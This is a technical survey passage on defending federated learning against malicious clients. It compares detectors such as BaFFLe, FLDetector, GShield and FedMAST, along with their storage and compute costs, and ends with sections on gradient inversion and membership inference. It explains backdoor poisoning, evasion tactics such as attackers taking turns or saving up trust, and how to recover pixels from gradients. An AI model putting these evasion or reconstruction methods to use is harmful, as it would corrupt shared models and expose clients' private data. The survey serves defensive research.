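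With 45 malicious clients out of 100, backdoors succeeded on 2–9% of triggered CIFAR-10 images. In about half of the test's rounds, at least half of the ten sampled clients were malicious, which defeats any detector that trusts the largest group.

The trust score matters most when every client in a round is malicious, because the server would otherwise have to choose between two malicious groups. The score lets it reject both. If 85 of 100 clients are malicious, about 18% of rounds are like this. In a test with that many attackers, one backdoor's success rate stayed below 15%, which Ali and colleagues attribute to the trust scores.

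AGSD did worse when clients' data differed widely. On a dataset of traffic signs, Ali and colleagues gave 70% of each class's images to one group of clients. AGSD's accuracy fell to 9%. When the server used unrelated images for its test, accuracy was 54% and the backdoor succeeded 45% of the time. Plain averaging reached 91% accuracy, but the backdoor succeeded 99% of the time.

A trust score doesn't record what a client sent, so the server can't re-examine old behaviour with a better test. If a backdoor passes the trust test, the attacker gains trust in every round.

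### Loss trends and a penalty that expires: FL-LTD

FL-LTD, the detector in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, keeps two numbers per client: the last loss the client reported and a penalty counter. In each round, the server computes the relative change in the client's loss ℓ_i:

$$\Delta_i^t = \frac{|\ell_i^t - \ell_i^{t-1}|}{\ell_i^{t-1} + \epsilon}$$

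The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The server flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high, which may mean that the client isn't really training. It then sets the client's counter to a fixed value, and the counter falls by one in each round without a new flag. The server gives the client's update less weight until the counter reaches zero. For example, if the fixed value is 3 and the server flags a client in round 10, the client's update has less weight in rounds 10 to 12 and full weight again in round 13.

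The method reached 84% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 41% for plain averaging, in a test with five clients, one of them malicious, over 20 rounds. Plain averaging doesn't use the reported loss, so the attacker's false reports alone can't explain its 41% accuracy. The malicious client must also have sent harmful updates, or the two runs differed in some other way.

The server cannot infer an update's direction from a loss, so an attacker can send a harmful update with a plausible loss. Reducing a client's weight is also a weak penalty, because an attacker whose weight is cut to a tenth can multiply its update by ten unless another rule limits the update's size.

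### BaFFLe: comparing recent global models

Some summaries contain no information about individual clients, so they also work when clients never return. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) keeps a short list of recent global models. After each round, the server sends the new model and the list to ten randomly chosen clients, who test the models on their own data.

For each class, these validating clients measure how the error rates changed from one model to the next. A new backdoor often raises the errors in one or two classes. If the latest change is an outlier compared with earlier ones, the client votes to reject the model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server returns to the previous model. Only accepted models enter the list.

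The main tests used a single attacker that tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. On CIFAR-10, with 20 past changes to compare and five votes needed for rejection, the validating clients caught every poisoned model and rejected about 2–3% of clean ones. On FEMNIST, clients missed every poisoned model when they had only ten past changes, and none when they had 20. On CIFAR-10, using 30 made detection worse, and in one setting clients missed 60% of the poisoned models.

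BaFFLe needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server. For the same reason, it can't identify the attacker, and rejecting a model also discards every honest client's update from that round. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten per round, about 67% of rounds include at least one attacker. If every attacker sent an obvious backdoor whenever it was sampled, the server would keep discarding about two-thirds of rounds because it couldn't tell which clients to exclude.

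Malicious validating clients can also vote falsely. Rejecting a model must take more votes than there are malicious voters, or they could block any model. The threshold must also be low enough for the honest voters who notice a backdoor to reject the model on their own.

### GShield: two numbers for the whole federation

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, reduce the record to a mean and a standard deviation. During the first few rounds, which they assume to be free of attacks, the server measures how similar the clients' gradients are in the last layer of the network. It divides the clients into two groups, takes the denser one as normal, and records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its similarity scores. After averaging these over the early rounds, the server no longer changes them. From then on, it accepts a client with similarity s_i only if:

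$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z$$

where z is a threshold. In one test, 50 clients classified network traffic, half of them took part in each round, and a quarter were malicious and relabelled one class as another. After five attack-free rounds, the final model still recognised 76.8% of the attacked class. With Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and a clustering defence called FLAME, it recognised less than 1%.

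More attack-free rounds didn't necessarily help. With 15 instead of five, the figure for GShield fell to 62.3%.

The attackers in these tests always waited until after the early rounds. An attacker present from the start could influence both numbers, which the server would then use for the rest of training. Fixed numbers may also become outdated, since honest gradients can grow more or less alike as the model improves. An honest client whose data always put it far from the mean also can't build up a record that would show it isn't an attacker.

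### SafeFL: turning early models into test data

SafeFL, the detector of Dou and colleagues, tests clients on artificial examples that the server derives from early global models. The server starts with arbitrary examples and adjusts them 5,000 to 10,000 times. Each time, it picks one of the stored models at random, trains it on the examples for 15 steps, compares the result with the model stored 15 rounds later, and changes the examples to bring the two closer together. Training on the finished examples only needs to move a model in roughly the direction that real training did, so the examples don't need to resemble the clients' data.

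The server keeps poisoned models out of this history by grouping the clients' models in each early round and averaging only the largest group. This protects the history only if the models in that group come from honest clients.

One version of SafeFL then groups the clients by their models' errors on the artificial examples and accepts the largest group. On CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious, it reportedly classified all clients correctly in three attacks and 96% of them in a fourth, which mixed two types of attacker.

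The other version rejects every client whose error is above the median, which is about half of them. Without an attack, it should classify only about 50% of clients correctly, but Dou and colleagues report 94% on CIFAR-10. This discrepancy and the swapped error columns are both reasons to treat their detection figures with caution.

SafeFL builds its examples once, so they reflect only early training. The error floor in Theorem II applies to both SafeFL and GShield, but BaFFLe also has the validating clients' own data as evidence.

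### FedMAST: combining pooled and individual records

FedMAST, the detector in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, keeps both kinds of record. The pooled record is a baseline for normal updates, made up of the typical value and spread of each structural feature across the updates the server accepted over the last 20 rounds. The server adds an update to the baseline only if its suspicion score is no higher than the round's median, and adds nothing from a round that looks suspicious. This makes it harder for attackers to shift the baseline gradually.

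The individual part includes a running average for each client, which helps against attackers that keep every layer of their update pointing in a normal direction. Such an attack can still slightly change how concentrated a layer's update is along a few directions. The server measures this as a positive or negative number s_i and updates the client's average D_i each time the client takes part:

$$D_i \leftarrow 0.7\,D_i + 0.3\,s_i$$

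Random deviations tend to cancel out because they have different signs, while a persistent deviation remains. The table shows the results of testing FedMAST against this attack on CIFAR-10 with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Backdoor success | Malicious updates caught | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 99.7% | 23.0% |
| Without the running average | 24.1% | 29.6% | 25.0% |
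| Single-round measurement without signs | 22.7% | 34.6% | 28.5% |
| Without the history components | 5.7% | 67.5% | 18.2% |

This is some of the most direct evidence that keeping a record of each client can help detect an attack that isn't visible in single rounds. It isn't conclusive, because the third version removes both the averaging and the signs, and either change could explain the difference.

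The drawback is a large number of false alarms, which fall disproportionately on a few clients. Across the six main tests, five clients sent only 6.5% of all honest updates but accounted for a third of the honest updates that the server rejected. The server rejected 69% of their honest updates, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall. The flagging rule may contribute to this. A client becomes suspect when its average is in the top 15% and above 0.5. Some clients are always in the top 15%, so only the 0.5 threshold prevents the server from always flagging some of them.

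The main tests also began with a baseline from 50 earlier rounds without attacks, an advantage that a new federation wouldn't have. The designers left for future work the problem of attackers who change their identities.

### Attackers that take turns

A client's record is useful only if its past behaviour helps predict its present behaviour. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, show how attackers can exploit this by taking turns. In their example, three clients use worker momentum, and exactly one is malicious in each round.

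Suppose each client's momentum averages its gradients over about 30 rounds, so β is 29/30, and clients take turns being malicious for ten rounds each. During its turn, a client keeps a bias of size v in its momentum. Afterwards it adds only honest gradients, but the bias fades by just one-thirtieth per round, so about 51% of it remains when the client's next turn begins 20 rounds later.

After the first cycle, one client therefore always has the full bias, another has at least 71% of it, and the third has about half or more. Ignoring noise, the median of the three never falls below 0.71v, even though two of the three clients are honest in every round. The attackers need only 90 switches, far fewer than one per round.

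Longer averages are more vulnerable when the attackers change over time. Dorfman and colleagues trained a model on MNIST with 17 clients, eight of them malicious, and picked new attackers at regular intervals. Momentum failed with β at 0.99, which averages about 100 rounds, when the attackers changed every 100 rounds. It still worked well with β at 0.9 when they changed every 20 rounds.

SafeguardSGD, an earlier method, restarts its record at fixed intervals. It can cope with attackers that change between intervals, but attackers can also change during one, so restarting the record solves only part of the problem.

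### Averaging within a round instead

The remedy that Dorfman and colleagues propose, DynaBRO, reduces noise without carrying a record from one round to the next. Clients compute several gradients within a round and average those. Computing a very large batch every time would be too expensive, so the server chooses the batch size at random:

$$g = g^0 + 2^J\,(g^J - g^{J-1})$$

Here g^j is the result of a robust rule when each client averages 2^j gradients. J is 1 in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter, 3 in an eighth, and so on. Multiplying by 2^J compensates for how rarely large batches occur, so on average the corrections add up to what the server would get if it always used the largest batch. For 1,000 rounds, each client computes about nine gradients per round on average, though an occasional round needs 512.

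A client that turns malicious between rounds gains nothing from its honest past, because the server has no record of it. A client could still switch partway through a round and corrupt some of its gradients. DynaBRO therefore drops the correction if g^J and g^{J−1} are too far apart. With this safeguard, clients can switch mid-round in roughly √T of the T rounds without slowing training much.

On MNIST, the method's accuracy hardly depended on how often the attackers changed. On CIFAR-10, each of 25 clients had a small chance in each round of becoming malicious for a fixed period. Momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO when few clients were malicious at a time. DynaBRO did much better when attacks were more frequent or lasted longer, so that attackers sometimes formed a majority. The experiments left out the safeguard and gave all methods the same total number of gradients.

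DynaBRO assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the operator knows a limit on the noise. Dorfman and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when clients' distributions differ.

### Trust that an attacker saves up

A single attacker can exploit a record by behaving well until it has a high score and then attacking, as Tertulino and colleagues warned. AGSD's published rule is vulnerable to this because it sets no upper limit on the score and old points never expire.

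Suppose a client gains 0.9 points each time the server accepts its update and loses 0.7 each time the server rejects it. After 100 acceptances it has 90 points, and it takes 129 rejections to use them up. During this time the server still uses the test result for each new update, but if the test misses a poisoned update, the score won't catch it.

The usual solution is to let old points decay. If the server multiplies the score by 0.9 before each change, a client can never have more than 9 points, however long it behaves well.

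| | No decay | Score multiplied by 0.9 each time |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that use up 10 good appearances | 13 | 6 |
| Rejections that use up 100 good appearances | 129 | 8 |
| Good appearances that make up for 100 rejections | 78 | 6 |

The drawback, shown in the last row, is that an attacker needs only six good appearances to regain a positive score, even after 100 rejections. Decay also doesn't stop alternating attacks, because a client that alternates between acceptance and rejection gains more than it loses under both rules, and its score eventually stays positive.

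FL-LTD's counter avoids the problem of saved-up trust because it gives no credit for good behaviour. Every flag brings the same penalty, whether the client has behaved well for two rounds or 200. A server could also make gains in trust smaller than losses, so that an attacker needs many good rounds to make up for each bad one, but honest clients would then take longer to recover from false alarms.

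The operator must also decide whether scores decay with each round or with each appearance. All five clients in the FL-LTD test took part in every round, so the choice made no difference there. If clients return only every ten rounds on average, a three-round penalty will usually have expired before a flagged client comes back. Counting appearances instead keeps the penalty in force, but it also lets a client keep an old trust score through a long absence.

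### Honest clients whose data change

An honest client's behaviour can also change suddenly, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a bank opens branches in another country. A detector that compares a client with its past may flag this as the start of an attack.

How long the client remains under suspicion depends on the summary. With momentum, the new data make up 65% of the average after ten appearances if β is 0.9, but only 10% if β is 0.99. FoolsGold's total keeps every old update, so the new data have to outweigh the client's entire past. FL-LTD may flag the jump in loss once and restore the client's full weight within a few rounds. GShield doesn't compare the client with its past, but it will reject the client for the rest of training if the new gradients fall outside the fixed range.

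Faster decay helps these clients, but it leaves fewer rounds to detect a steady bias. With β at 0.9, the average reduces noise only as much as a plain average of 19 updates would, which is too few to catch most attackers in the 36-round example. A server could keep a fast and a slow average for each client, much as MUD-HoG keeps two histories. If only the fast average changed, the server could temporarily reduce the client's weight and wait for more evidence before excluding it.

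## Working out storage, computing and communication

The storage needed to track clients depends mostly on whether the server keeps scores or whole updates. With 100 clients and a small image model, ten scores per client take up 4 kB, one update per client takes up 4 GB, and an archive of every update takes up 4 TB. Although tracking requires storage, comparing a client with its own past can take much less computation than the tests some stateless detectors run in every round.

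### Storage at each level of memory

Suppose a federation has M clients, m of which take part in each of T rounds. The model has p parameters, each of b bytes. In the main example, all 100 clients take part in each of the 1,000 rounds, and the model has 10 million parameters of 4 bytes each, so an update is 40 MB.

| What the server keeps | Bytes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
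| s scores per client | sMb | 4 kB for ten scores |
| N past global models | Npb | 1 GB for 25 models |
| One update per client | Mpb | 4 GB |
| N updates per client | NMpb | 40 GB for ten updates |
| Every update | mTpb | 4 TB |

FLDetector combines several of these. Zhang and colleagues put its storage at order Np, for the recent changes in the global model and in the combined update. With a window of ten rounds, that is 20 vectors, or 0.8 GB. The equation that predicts a client's next update starts from its previous one, so the server apparently also has to keep each client's previous update. That would take another 4 GB, which the stated figure doesn't include. The distances used to compute the suspicion scores add only 4 kB.

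Global history takes the same space however many clients there are. SafeFL needs its 25 early models only to build its artificial examples. Dou and colleagues build these once, so the server could then delete the models and keep 100 examples, which take up about 1.2 MB if they are the size of CIFAR-10 images.

An archive of every update is mainly useful for tracing attackers afterwards or repairing the model, as the FedRecover method does. Saving only every tenth round, as Jia and colleagues do, reduces the 4 TB to 400 GB. *SMTFL* (2025) uses a separate storage server for clients' past gradients. If that server kept all of them, it would need 40 GB for each client in the example.

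Per-client storage grows with the number of clients that have ever sent the server an update. In the earlier example with a million phones, the server receives 200,000 updates from about 181,000 different phones. At 40 MB per update, storing only the latest one from each of these phones would take 7.2 TB, almost as much as the 8 TB needed to store all the updates. Yet only about 9% of updates would come from a phone that the server already had a record for.

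In some federations, clients exchange updates with their neighbours and there is no server. In *Gradient Purification* (2025), each client keeps one recording variable per neighbour and sends nothing extra. If each variable is as large as an update, a client with ten neighbours needs 400 MB of storage. A hundred such clients need 40 GB in total, ten times what a central server would need to store one update per client.

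### Memory needed during a round

Even a stateless detector needs memory during a round. With plain averaging, the server can add each update to a running sum and then delete it, so 80 MB is enough. Krum compares every pair of updates, so the server normally holds all 100 at once, which takes 4 GB.

FLDetector needs about 4.8 GB, because the server can overwrite a client's old update once it has measured the new one. When every client takes part in every round, FLDetector's peak storage is only 0.8 GB higher than Krum's, although it has to keep its data between rounds. The difference is larger when the server samples clients. With ten clients per round, Krum would need 0.4 GB, while storing one update for each of the 100 clients would still take 4 GB.

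### Computing cost on the server

For M clients, Zhang and colleagues give the number of operations FLDetector needs per round as of the order of:

$$N^3 + KBM^2 + (6N + 2M)\,p + NM$$

In this formula, K is the maximum number of clusters and B (unlike b above) is the number of random datasets used to choose how many clusters to use. With the paper's settings of K = 10 and B = 20, the total in the example is about 2.6 billion operations. Measuring the clients' distances accounts for 2 billion of these and the Hessian calculation for most of the rest. The clustering needs only about 2 million, because it works on one score per client.

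Krum measures the distance between every pair of client updates. With 100 clients there are 4,950 pairs, so at two operations per parameter it needs about 99 billion operations. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clients, so with 1,000 clients Krum would need about 10 trillion operations, compared with about 21 billion for FLDetector.

FLANDERS would be impossible to run on all the parameters. The matrix that describes how parameters influence one another would have 10¹⁴ entries and take up 400 TB. An earlier version of the FLANDERS paper, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, gives the cost of each repetition of the fitting procedure. If d is the number of parameters in the forecast, it is of the order of:

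$$d^3 + dm^2 + m^3 + d^2m$$

With all 10 million parameters, the first term alone is 10²¹ operations. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 30 years to run the 100 repetitions in one round. With a sample of 500 parameters, the 100 repetitions need about 16 billion operations. The matrices and two rounds of history take up about 1.4 MB.

Gabrielli and colleagues suggest refitting the matrices less often than every round to save more computation. In their tests with 20% malicious clients, FLANDERS with plain averaging took much less time than Bulyan, a robust rule that applies Krum repeatedly, and was about as accurate.

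Detectors that run each client's model usually need more computing than any of these. A network needs at least two operations per parameter to process an image, and about six to train on one. Convolutional networks need more because they reuse each parameter many times. The table gives rough minimum counts for the example.

| Detector | Main work in each round | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | One distance per client and the Hessian calculation | 2.6 billion |
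| FLANDERS | Fitting a forecast for 500 parameters | 16 billion |
| Krum | 4,950 distances | 99 billion |
| SafeFL | Running 100 models on 100 examples | 200 billion |
| SURA | Training 100 models for 12 steps on ten images | 720 billion |

For comparison, a client needs at least 30 billion operations to train once on 500 images. SafeFL also requires a large initial computation. If every training step uses all 100 artificial examples, 5,000 adjustments with 15 steps each require 450 trillion operations, not counting those needed to calculate how to adjust the examples. Averaged over 1,000 rounds, this is 450 billion operations per round, more than the detection itself requires.

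These counts don't translate directly into running times, since processors run some kinds of calculation much faster than others. But they show that a stateless detector doesn't necessarily need less computation than a stateful one. SURA keeps no record of clients but needs well over 200 times as many operations as FLDetector.

### Communication

In the example, each client downloads a 40 MB model and uploads a 40 MB update every round. This adds up to 8 GB per round across the federation, or 8 TB over all of training. Most detectors add little or nothing to this. FLDetector requires no extra computing or communication from clients. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, each client sends its training loss along with its update, which adds a few bytes.

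BaFFLe requires much more communication because clients need the recent global models to test the newest one. Andreina and colleagues estimate that each selected client must download an extra 200 MB or so, for 20 models of about 10 MB each, and that compression could reduce this to 20 MB. With the example's 40 MB models, the uncompressed history would be 800 MB.

Clients that return often can avoid most of this download by keeping the history on their devices, which would take 800 MB of storage. They would then download only the models added since their last visit. A client that took part in every round would need only the newest model, which it downloads for training anyway. In the FEMNIST test of BaFFLe, the server picked ten of 3,550 clients per round, so the average gap between a client's visits was 355 rounds, and most returning clients would have needed the whole history again.

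Validation also takes computing on the client. Testing 20 models on 500 images takes at least 200 billion operations, almost seven times as many as training one model once on the same images. A client that returns often could avoid much of this work by saving its earlier test results.

### A model with 7 billion parameters

A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up 28 GB at 4 bytes per parameter. Instead of training the whole model, clients can keep it fixed and train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. A common type, the low-rank adapter, represents the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin matrices.

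Suppose the model has 32 layers and clients adapt two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each. With a rank of 8, each adapter has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 parameters. The 64 adapters have about 4.2 million parameters in total, so an update is 17 MB, less than half the size of an update in the image model example.

| | Image model | Language model, whole | Language model, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 40 MB | 28 GB | 17 MB |
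| Ten scores per client | 4 kB | 4 kB | 4 kB |
| FLDetector's global history | 0.8 GB | 560 GB | 0.34 GB |
| One update per client | 4 GB | 2.8 TB | 1.7 GB |
| Ten updates per client | 40 GB | 28 TB | 17 GB |
| Every update | 4 TB | 2,800 TB | 1.7 TB |
| BaFFLe's history of 20 models | 0.8 GB | 560 GB | 0.34 GB |

If clients send whole models, memory and communication are problems as well as storage. Krum would need 2.8 TB of working memory even without keeping any record, and each client would send and receive 56 GB per round. Writing 2.8 TB to disk at 1 GB per second would take about 47 minutes.

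Adapters make each client's record small again, but running each client's model still takes a lot of computation. Although the server needs only one copy of the original 28 GB model, it has to run the whole model with each client's adapters. Testing 100 clients on 100 texts of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) each would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, while FLDetector's calculation on the adapters would take about 1 billion.

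FLDetector may not detect attacks on adapters as well as it detects attacks on image models. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so two adapters can have very different weights and still change the model in exactly the same way.

### Keeping a sample of the parameters

A server can shrink stored updates by keeping only some of their parameters. FLANDERS keeps 500 parameters, which take up 2 kB per client per round. Even 100 were enough in one set of tests, but the sample has to stay secret. To draw a new sample each round, the server would have to store every client's full model from the last two rounds, which would take 8 GB in the example.

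Small samples can also miss attacks that change few parameters. If an attacker changes 0.1% of the parameters, the probability that a random sample of 500 contains none of them is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. With a sample of 3,000, the probability falls to 5%.

Sampling values from only one layer leaves the rest of the model unchecked. In *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019) took 3,000 random values from the last convolutional layer and used an autoencoder to look for unusual ones. They tested the method on FEMNIST with 20 clients per round, 30% of them malicious. When the server dropped clients with above-average anomaly scores, the model was almost as accurate as without an attack.

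The attackers reversed the signs of their models, added noise or trained in the wrong direction. Such crude attacks would probably show up in almost any layer. A more careful attacker could leave the last convolutional layer alone and change the others. Li and colleagues didn't compare their sample with full updates, so their results don't show how much the smaller input weakened detection.

### Random projection

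A random projection replaces an update with a much shorter list of numbers, each of which combines many parameters. In one simple version, the server assigns every parameter to one of k buckets at random, gives it a random plus or minus sign, and adds up each bucket. In another, it multiplies the update by a matrix of random numbers from a bell curve. The distance between two projected updates is then close to the original distance, with a typical relative error of about:

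$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2k}}$$

With k = 10,000, the error is about 0.7%, and each projected update takes 40 kB. Storing one update per client would take 4 MB instead of 4 GB. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so 40 kB would also be enough for an update to the whole language model.

FLDetector could use projections because it only needs the distance between an update and its prediction. An error of 0.7% is small compared with the difference between the typical honest score (0.005) and the typical malicious score (0.023) in the earlier example. This is a calculation, not a test of FLDetector.

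The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of compressing updates before clients send them. In *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026) tested a method that weights clients by how well their updates agree with a gradient computed from the server's trusted data. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which flipped their labels, and compressed updates to a tenth of their size.

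| Compression to a tenth | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 89.6% | 83.8% |
| Random sample of parameters | 89.1% | 54.6% |

The choice of compression hardly mattered without an attack, so a test with only honest clients would not have shown the difference. When Shestakov and colleagues only halved the updates, projection reached 86.2% against flipped labels. Compressing five times as much therefore lowered the result by about two percentage points.

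A further test helps explain the gap between the two methods. At half size, sampling and projection both preserved the relationship between random matrices well. With real gradients, sampling caused an average error of 0.20 in the inner product (a measure of how well two vectors agree), on a scale where the product of the vectors' lengths is 1, while projection caused an error of about 0.01. Real gradients are probably less even than random matrices, so a sample can miss the few parameters that matter most.

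But the angles between gradients changed by only 1.4 degrees on average with sampling and 0.8 with projection. Sampling therefore seems to distort lengths more than directions, so it may do less harm to detectors that compare only directions, such as FoolsGold.

The method in these tests uses a new projection in every round and shares it with the clients. With a stored record, the server would have to use the same projection every time so that it could compare updates across rounds. An attacker who knew that projection could make changes that cancel out in every bucket. The server would therefore have to keep it secret and apply it after receiving the full updates, which saves storage but not communication.

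The projection can also take up a lot of space. For a network with about 11 million parameters, Shestakov and colleagues calculate that ordinary random matrices would need about 37 TB to halve the size of an update. Building them from smaller matrices reduced this to 70 MB, and compressing and restoring an update took 6.5 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The bucket version doesn't need to store a matrix, because the server can regenerate the assignments from a short random seed.

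Projection doesn't suit every detector. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) points out that mixing the parameters destroys information about unusual values in individual ones. For example, the server couldn't use projected updates to take the median of each original parameter or to run a client's old model on new test data.

### Summary statistics and lower precision

A server can save more space by keeping only a few statistics about each update. The 28 features that FedMAST extracts would take up 11 MB for all 100,000 updates in the example. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) proposes compressing each update, restoring it and measuring how much it changed. The measurements include the relative error, the similarity in direction and the size before and after compression.

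Poisoning might change statistics that describe an update's fine structure, even if the update's length and direction look normal. Storing four of these statistics for every update would take 1.6 MB. However, they couldn't replace the totals that FoolsGold compares, because two updates that push the model in opposite directions can have the same four values.

Lower precision saves much less space but keeps every parameter. Using 2 bytes per parameter instead of 4 reduces the storage for one update per client from 4 GB to 2 GB, and using 1 byte reduces it to 1 GB.

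Rounding errors can hide the small distances that FLDetector measures. In the earlier one-parameter example, the typical honest client's update was 0.02 from its prediction, and the update from the attacker who reversed its gradient was 0.50 away. Rounding a stored value near 3 to a standard 2-byte number changes it by at most 0.001. With 1 byte and evenly spaced values from −4 to 4, the error can reach 0.016, almost as much as the honest client's distance. With half a byte, it can reach 0.27, enough to make the honest client look less predictable than the attacker.

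In a model with millions of parameters, rounding would probably increase every client's distance by a similar amount. The attacker would still have the largest distance, but by a smaller margin, and FLDetector's clustering step might no longer separate the attacker from honest clients.

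## What stored updates reveal, and how to limit it

Any detector that reads individual updates exposes clients' data, even if it deletes the updates at the end of the round. Krum and SURA need to read individual updates, just as FLDetector does.

Storing updates also increases how much a break-in can expose. In the earlier example with 100 clients, someone who breaks into the server during one round of Krum can copy 100 updates, while an archive of every update would give them 100,000. The archive would also let them compare each client's updates across rounds. Experiments show that a single update can leak training data, but few have measured how much more an observer learns from seeing more rounds.

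### How an update leaks training data

In the simplest case, the server can calculate a client's data exactly. Suppose a client computes its gradient from one image with pixel values x_k. Neuron j in the first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight w_jk, adds a bias b_j and gets z_j. The gradients of the loss ℓ are then:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}$$

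Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias's gradient gives the value of the corresponding pixel. If the bias has a gradient of 0.20 and three weights have gradients of 0.10, 0.16 and 0.02, the pixels are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. With a batch of several images, the same division usually gives only a blend of them.

For batches and other kinds of network, an attacker can use gradient matching. The attacker starts with random images, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them until it resembles the client's gradient. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe and test this attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*. They derive an error bound with a term proportional to the square root of batch size times image size, so a batch four times as large doubles that term. The proof assumes a smoother problem than neural networks usually present, but large batches and detailed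 images also weakened the attack in the experiments.

Federated averaging makes matching even harder because a client takes several training steps before it sends anything. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) explains that the server has only the first and last models, while the update is a sum of gradients at intermediate models that the server never receives. An attack that treats the update as one gradient fits it less well as the number of steps grows.

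A malicious server can get much better reconstructions by altering the model it sends out, though Guo and colleagues note that clients can detect this by checking the model. Sending only adapters doesn't remove the risk, since the attack recovered small images from adapter-style updates but failed on larger photographs.

Membership inference has the more modest aim of learning whether a client trained on a record the attacker already has, such as a patient's scan. If the client is a cancer clinic, the answer itself is sensitive. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports that, in a test on genomic data, one attack identified 92.31% of members while misclassifying at most 1% of non-members. The 92.31% is 12 out of 13 people, so it is far less precise than it looks.

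### What more rounds add

*Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) compared methods for reconstructing users' locations, and their success tended to decline in later rounds because gradients reveal less as the model converges. Membership inference, however, becomes more effective in later rounds because the model begins to memorise unusual examples.

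*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) measured what clients' updates reveal, using four clients training on CIFAR-100. The server observed five rounds in every case. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Rounds observed | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Every 5th round from 5 to 25 | 57.4% |
| Every 10th round from 10 to 50 | 76.5% |
| Every 50th round from 50 to 250 | 79.5% |
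| Every 50th round from 100 to 300 | 85.1% |

These results show the effect of when the server observes updates, not of how many rounds it observes. *Efficient passive membership inference attack in federated learning* (Zari, Xu and Neglia, 2021) comes closest to testing the number of rounds directly. On Purchase100, a set of shopping records, observing 30 rounds instead of five raised the accuracy of the paper's attack from 60.1% to 62.3%. The older attack from the 2018 study reached 72.4% with five rounds, so the choice of attack mattered far more than the extra 25 rounds.

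Other results suggest a much larger gain. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FedMIA*, measure how closely a client's update points in the same direction as the gradient of the candidate record. For each round t, the server compares this similarity M_t with the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t among other clients, and then averages over T rounds:

$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Phi\!\left(\frac{M_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

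Φ converts each result into a number between 0 and 1, which should average about 0.5 for a non-member. A member that averaged 0.6 would be impossible to pick out in one round, but after 100 independent rounds its average would be about 3.5 standard errors above 0.5. The same averaging exposes the attacker in the 36-round example. In practice the rounds aren't independent, so averaging helps less.

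Zhu and colleagues also tested two older attacks based on the same similarity. Grad-Cosine appears to use a single round, and Avg-Cosine averages over rounds. The table shows the share of members each attack identified while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of non-members.

| Model and data | Grad-Cosine | Avg-Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 5.5% | 44.0% |
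| AlexNet, skin conditions | 9.5% | 41.0% |
| ResNet18, skin conditions | 0.7% | 19.9% |
| Image generator, Tiny-ImageNet | 2.4% | 1.8% |

If that reading of the two attacks is right, more rounds let an observer identify many more members with near certainty, except in the image generator. The AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, is a broader measure and changed less. In the first row, it rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The success of the researchers' own attack levelled off after about 200 rounds.

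That attack identified 68.7% of members with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, ran it on the same kind of model and data and identified 12.4%. They trained for 100 rounds and used a snapshot from every tenth round, while Zhu and colleagues trained for 300 and used a snapshot from every round. The smaller number of snapshots may explain part of the difference, but so may the shorter training. Bai and colleagues say that information from several rounds makes attacks much stronger. Their main comparison includes seven attacks that use such information, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.89, but no attack limited to one round.

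The evidence on reconstruction is more indirect. *AGIC* (2022) combines updates that a client computed on the same data and reports image quality up to 50% higher than two earlier attacks, but that gain is for the whole method, not for combining updates alone. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (Bhujel, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that longer sequences of gradients gave better reconstructions of what a robot-like agent saw, with diminishing returns. Unlike in ordinary federated averaging, the attacker received a separate gradient for every step, and the data were consecutive camera frames, which look alike.

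The evidence that a longer record leaks more is limited, and estimates of the effect vary widely. Even a ten-round window late in training may reveal nearly as much about membership as a long archive. On CIFAR-100, the attack of Zari and colleagues was right 87.9% of the time with ten consecutive rounds from the end of training, compared with 89.5% with five rounds spread across the last 200.

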